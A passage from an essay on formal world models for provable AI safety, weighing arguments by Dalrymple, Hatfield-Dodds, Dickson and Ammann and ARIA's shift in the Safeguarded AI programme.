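*RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of hardware designs, recommends combining different models or settling their disagreements by simulation. This advice has a similar weakness. Simulation can provide the independent evidence that the critics lack, but if they all miss the same flaw, they won't disagree about it and it won't be simulated. For a world model, it would be safer to run some experiments even when the critics agree, and to give critics different references, such as maintenance records, accident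 reports and measurements from unusual conditions.

### Replies from defenders and sceptics

Dalrymple and colleagues defend the proposal against the objection that the world is too complex to model. They point out that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This helps with the drone's stated sensor bound, which engineers can question and test, but it helps less with an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as the absence of ice on the wings.

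They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is strongest for deliberate harm, which requires the system to predict the results of its actions. It does not cover accidents, which can happen because the system failed to predict something. The knowledge behind a successful plan may also be stored in a neural network in a form that engineers cannot inspect or use in a proof.

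In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches a partly unknown reality. He would rather researchers work directly on what could go wrong. But a list of threats can have omissions too, so his alternative faces the same difficulty, and it offers no proof covering the threats people have identified.

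The two sides disagree less about narrow applications. Dickson expects formal methods to keep making cars and drones safer, though without guaranteeing that they will never crash. Ammann says the approach suits systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots. They disagree mainly about how far the approach can extend. Dickson thinks most of the serious threats from AI involve people and environments too complex to model, while Ammann expects AI tools to make much larger models practical.

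There is little evidence from physical systems to settle this. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the programme has dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes and now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, not to a failure of world models, and its existing projects on physical applications will continue to their planned end. For subjects with uncertain causes, such as climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests that researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent instead of correct, but a consistent model can still leave out the phenomenon that matters.
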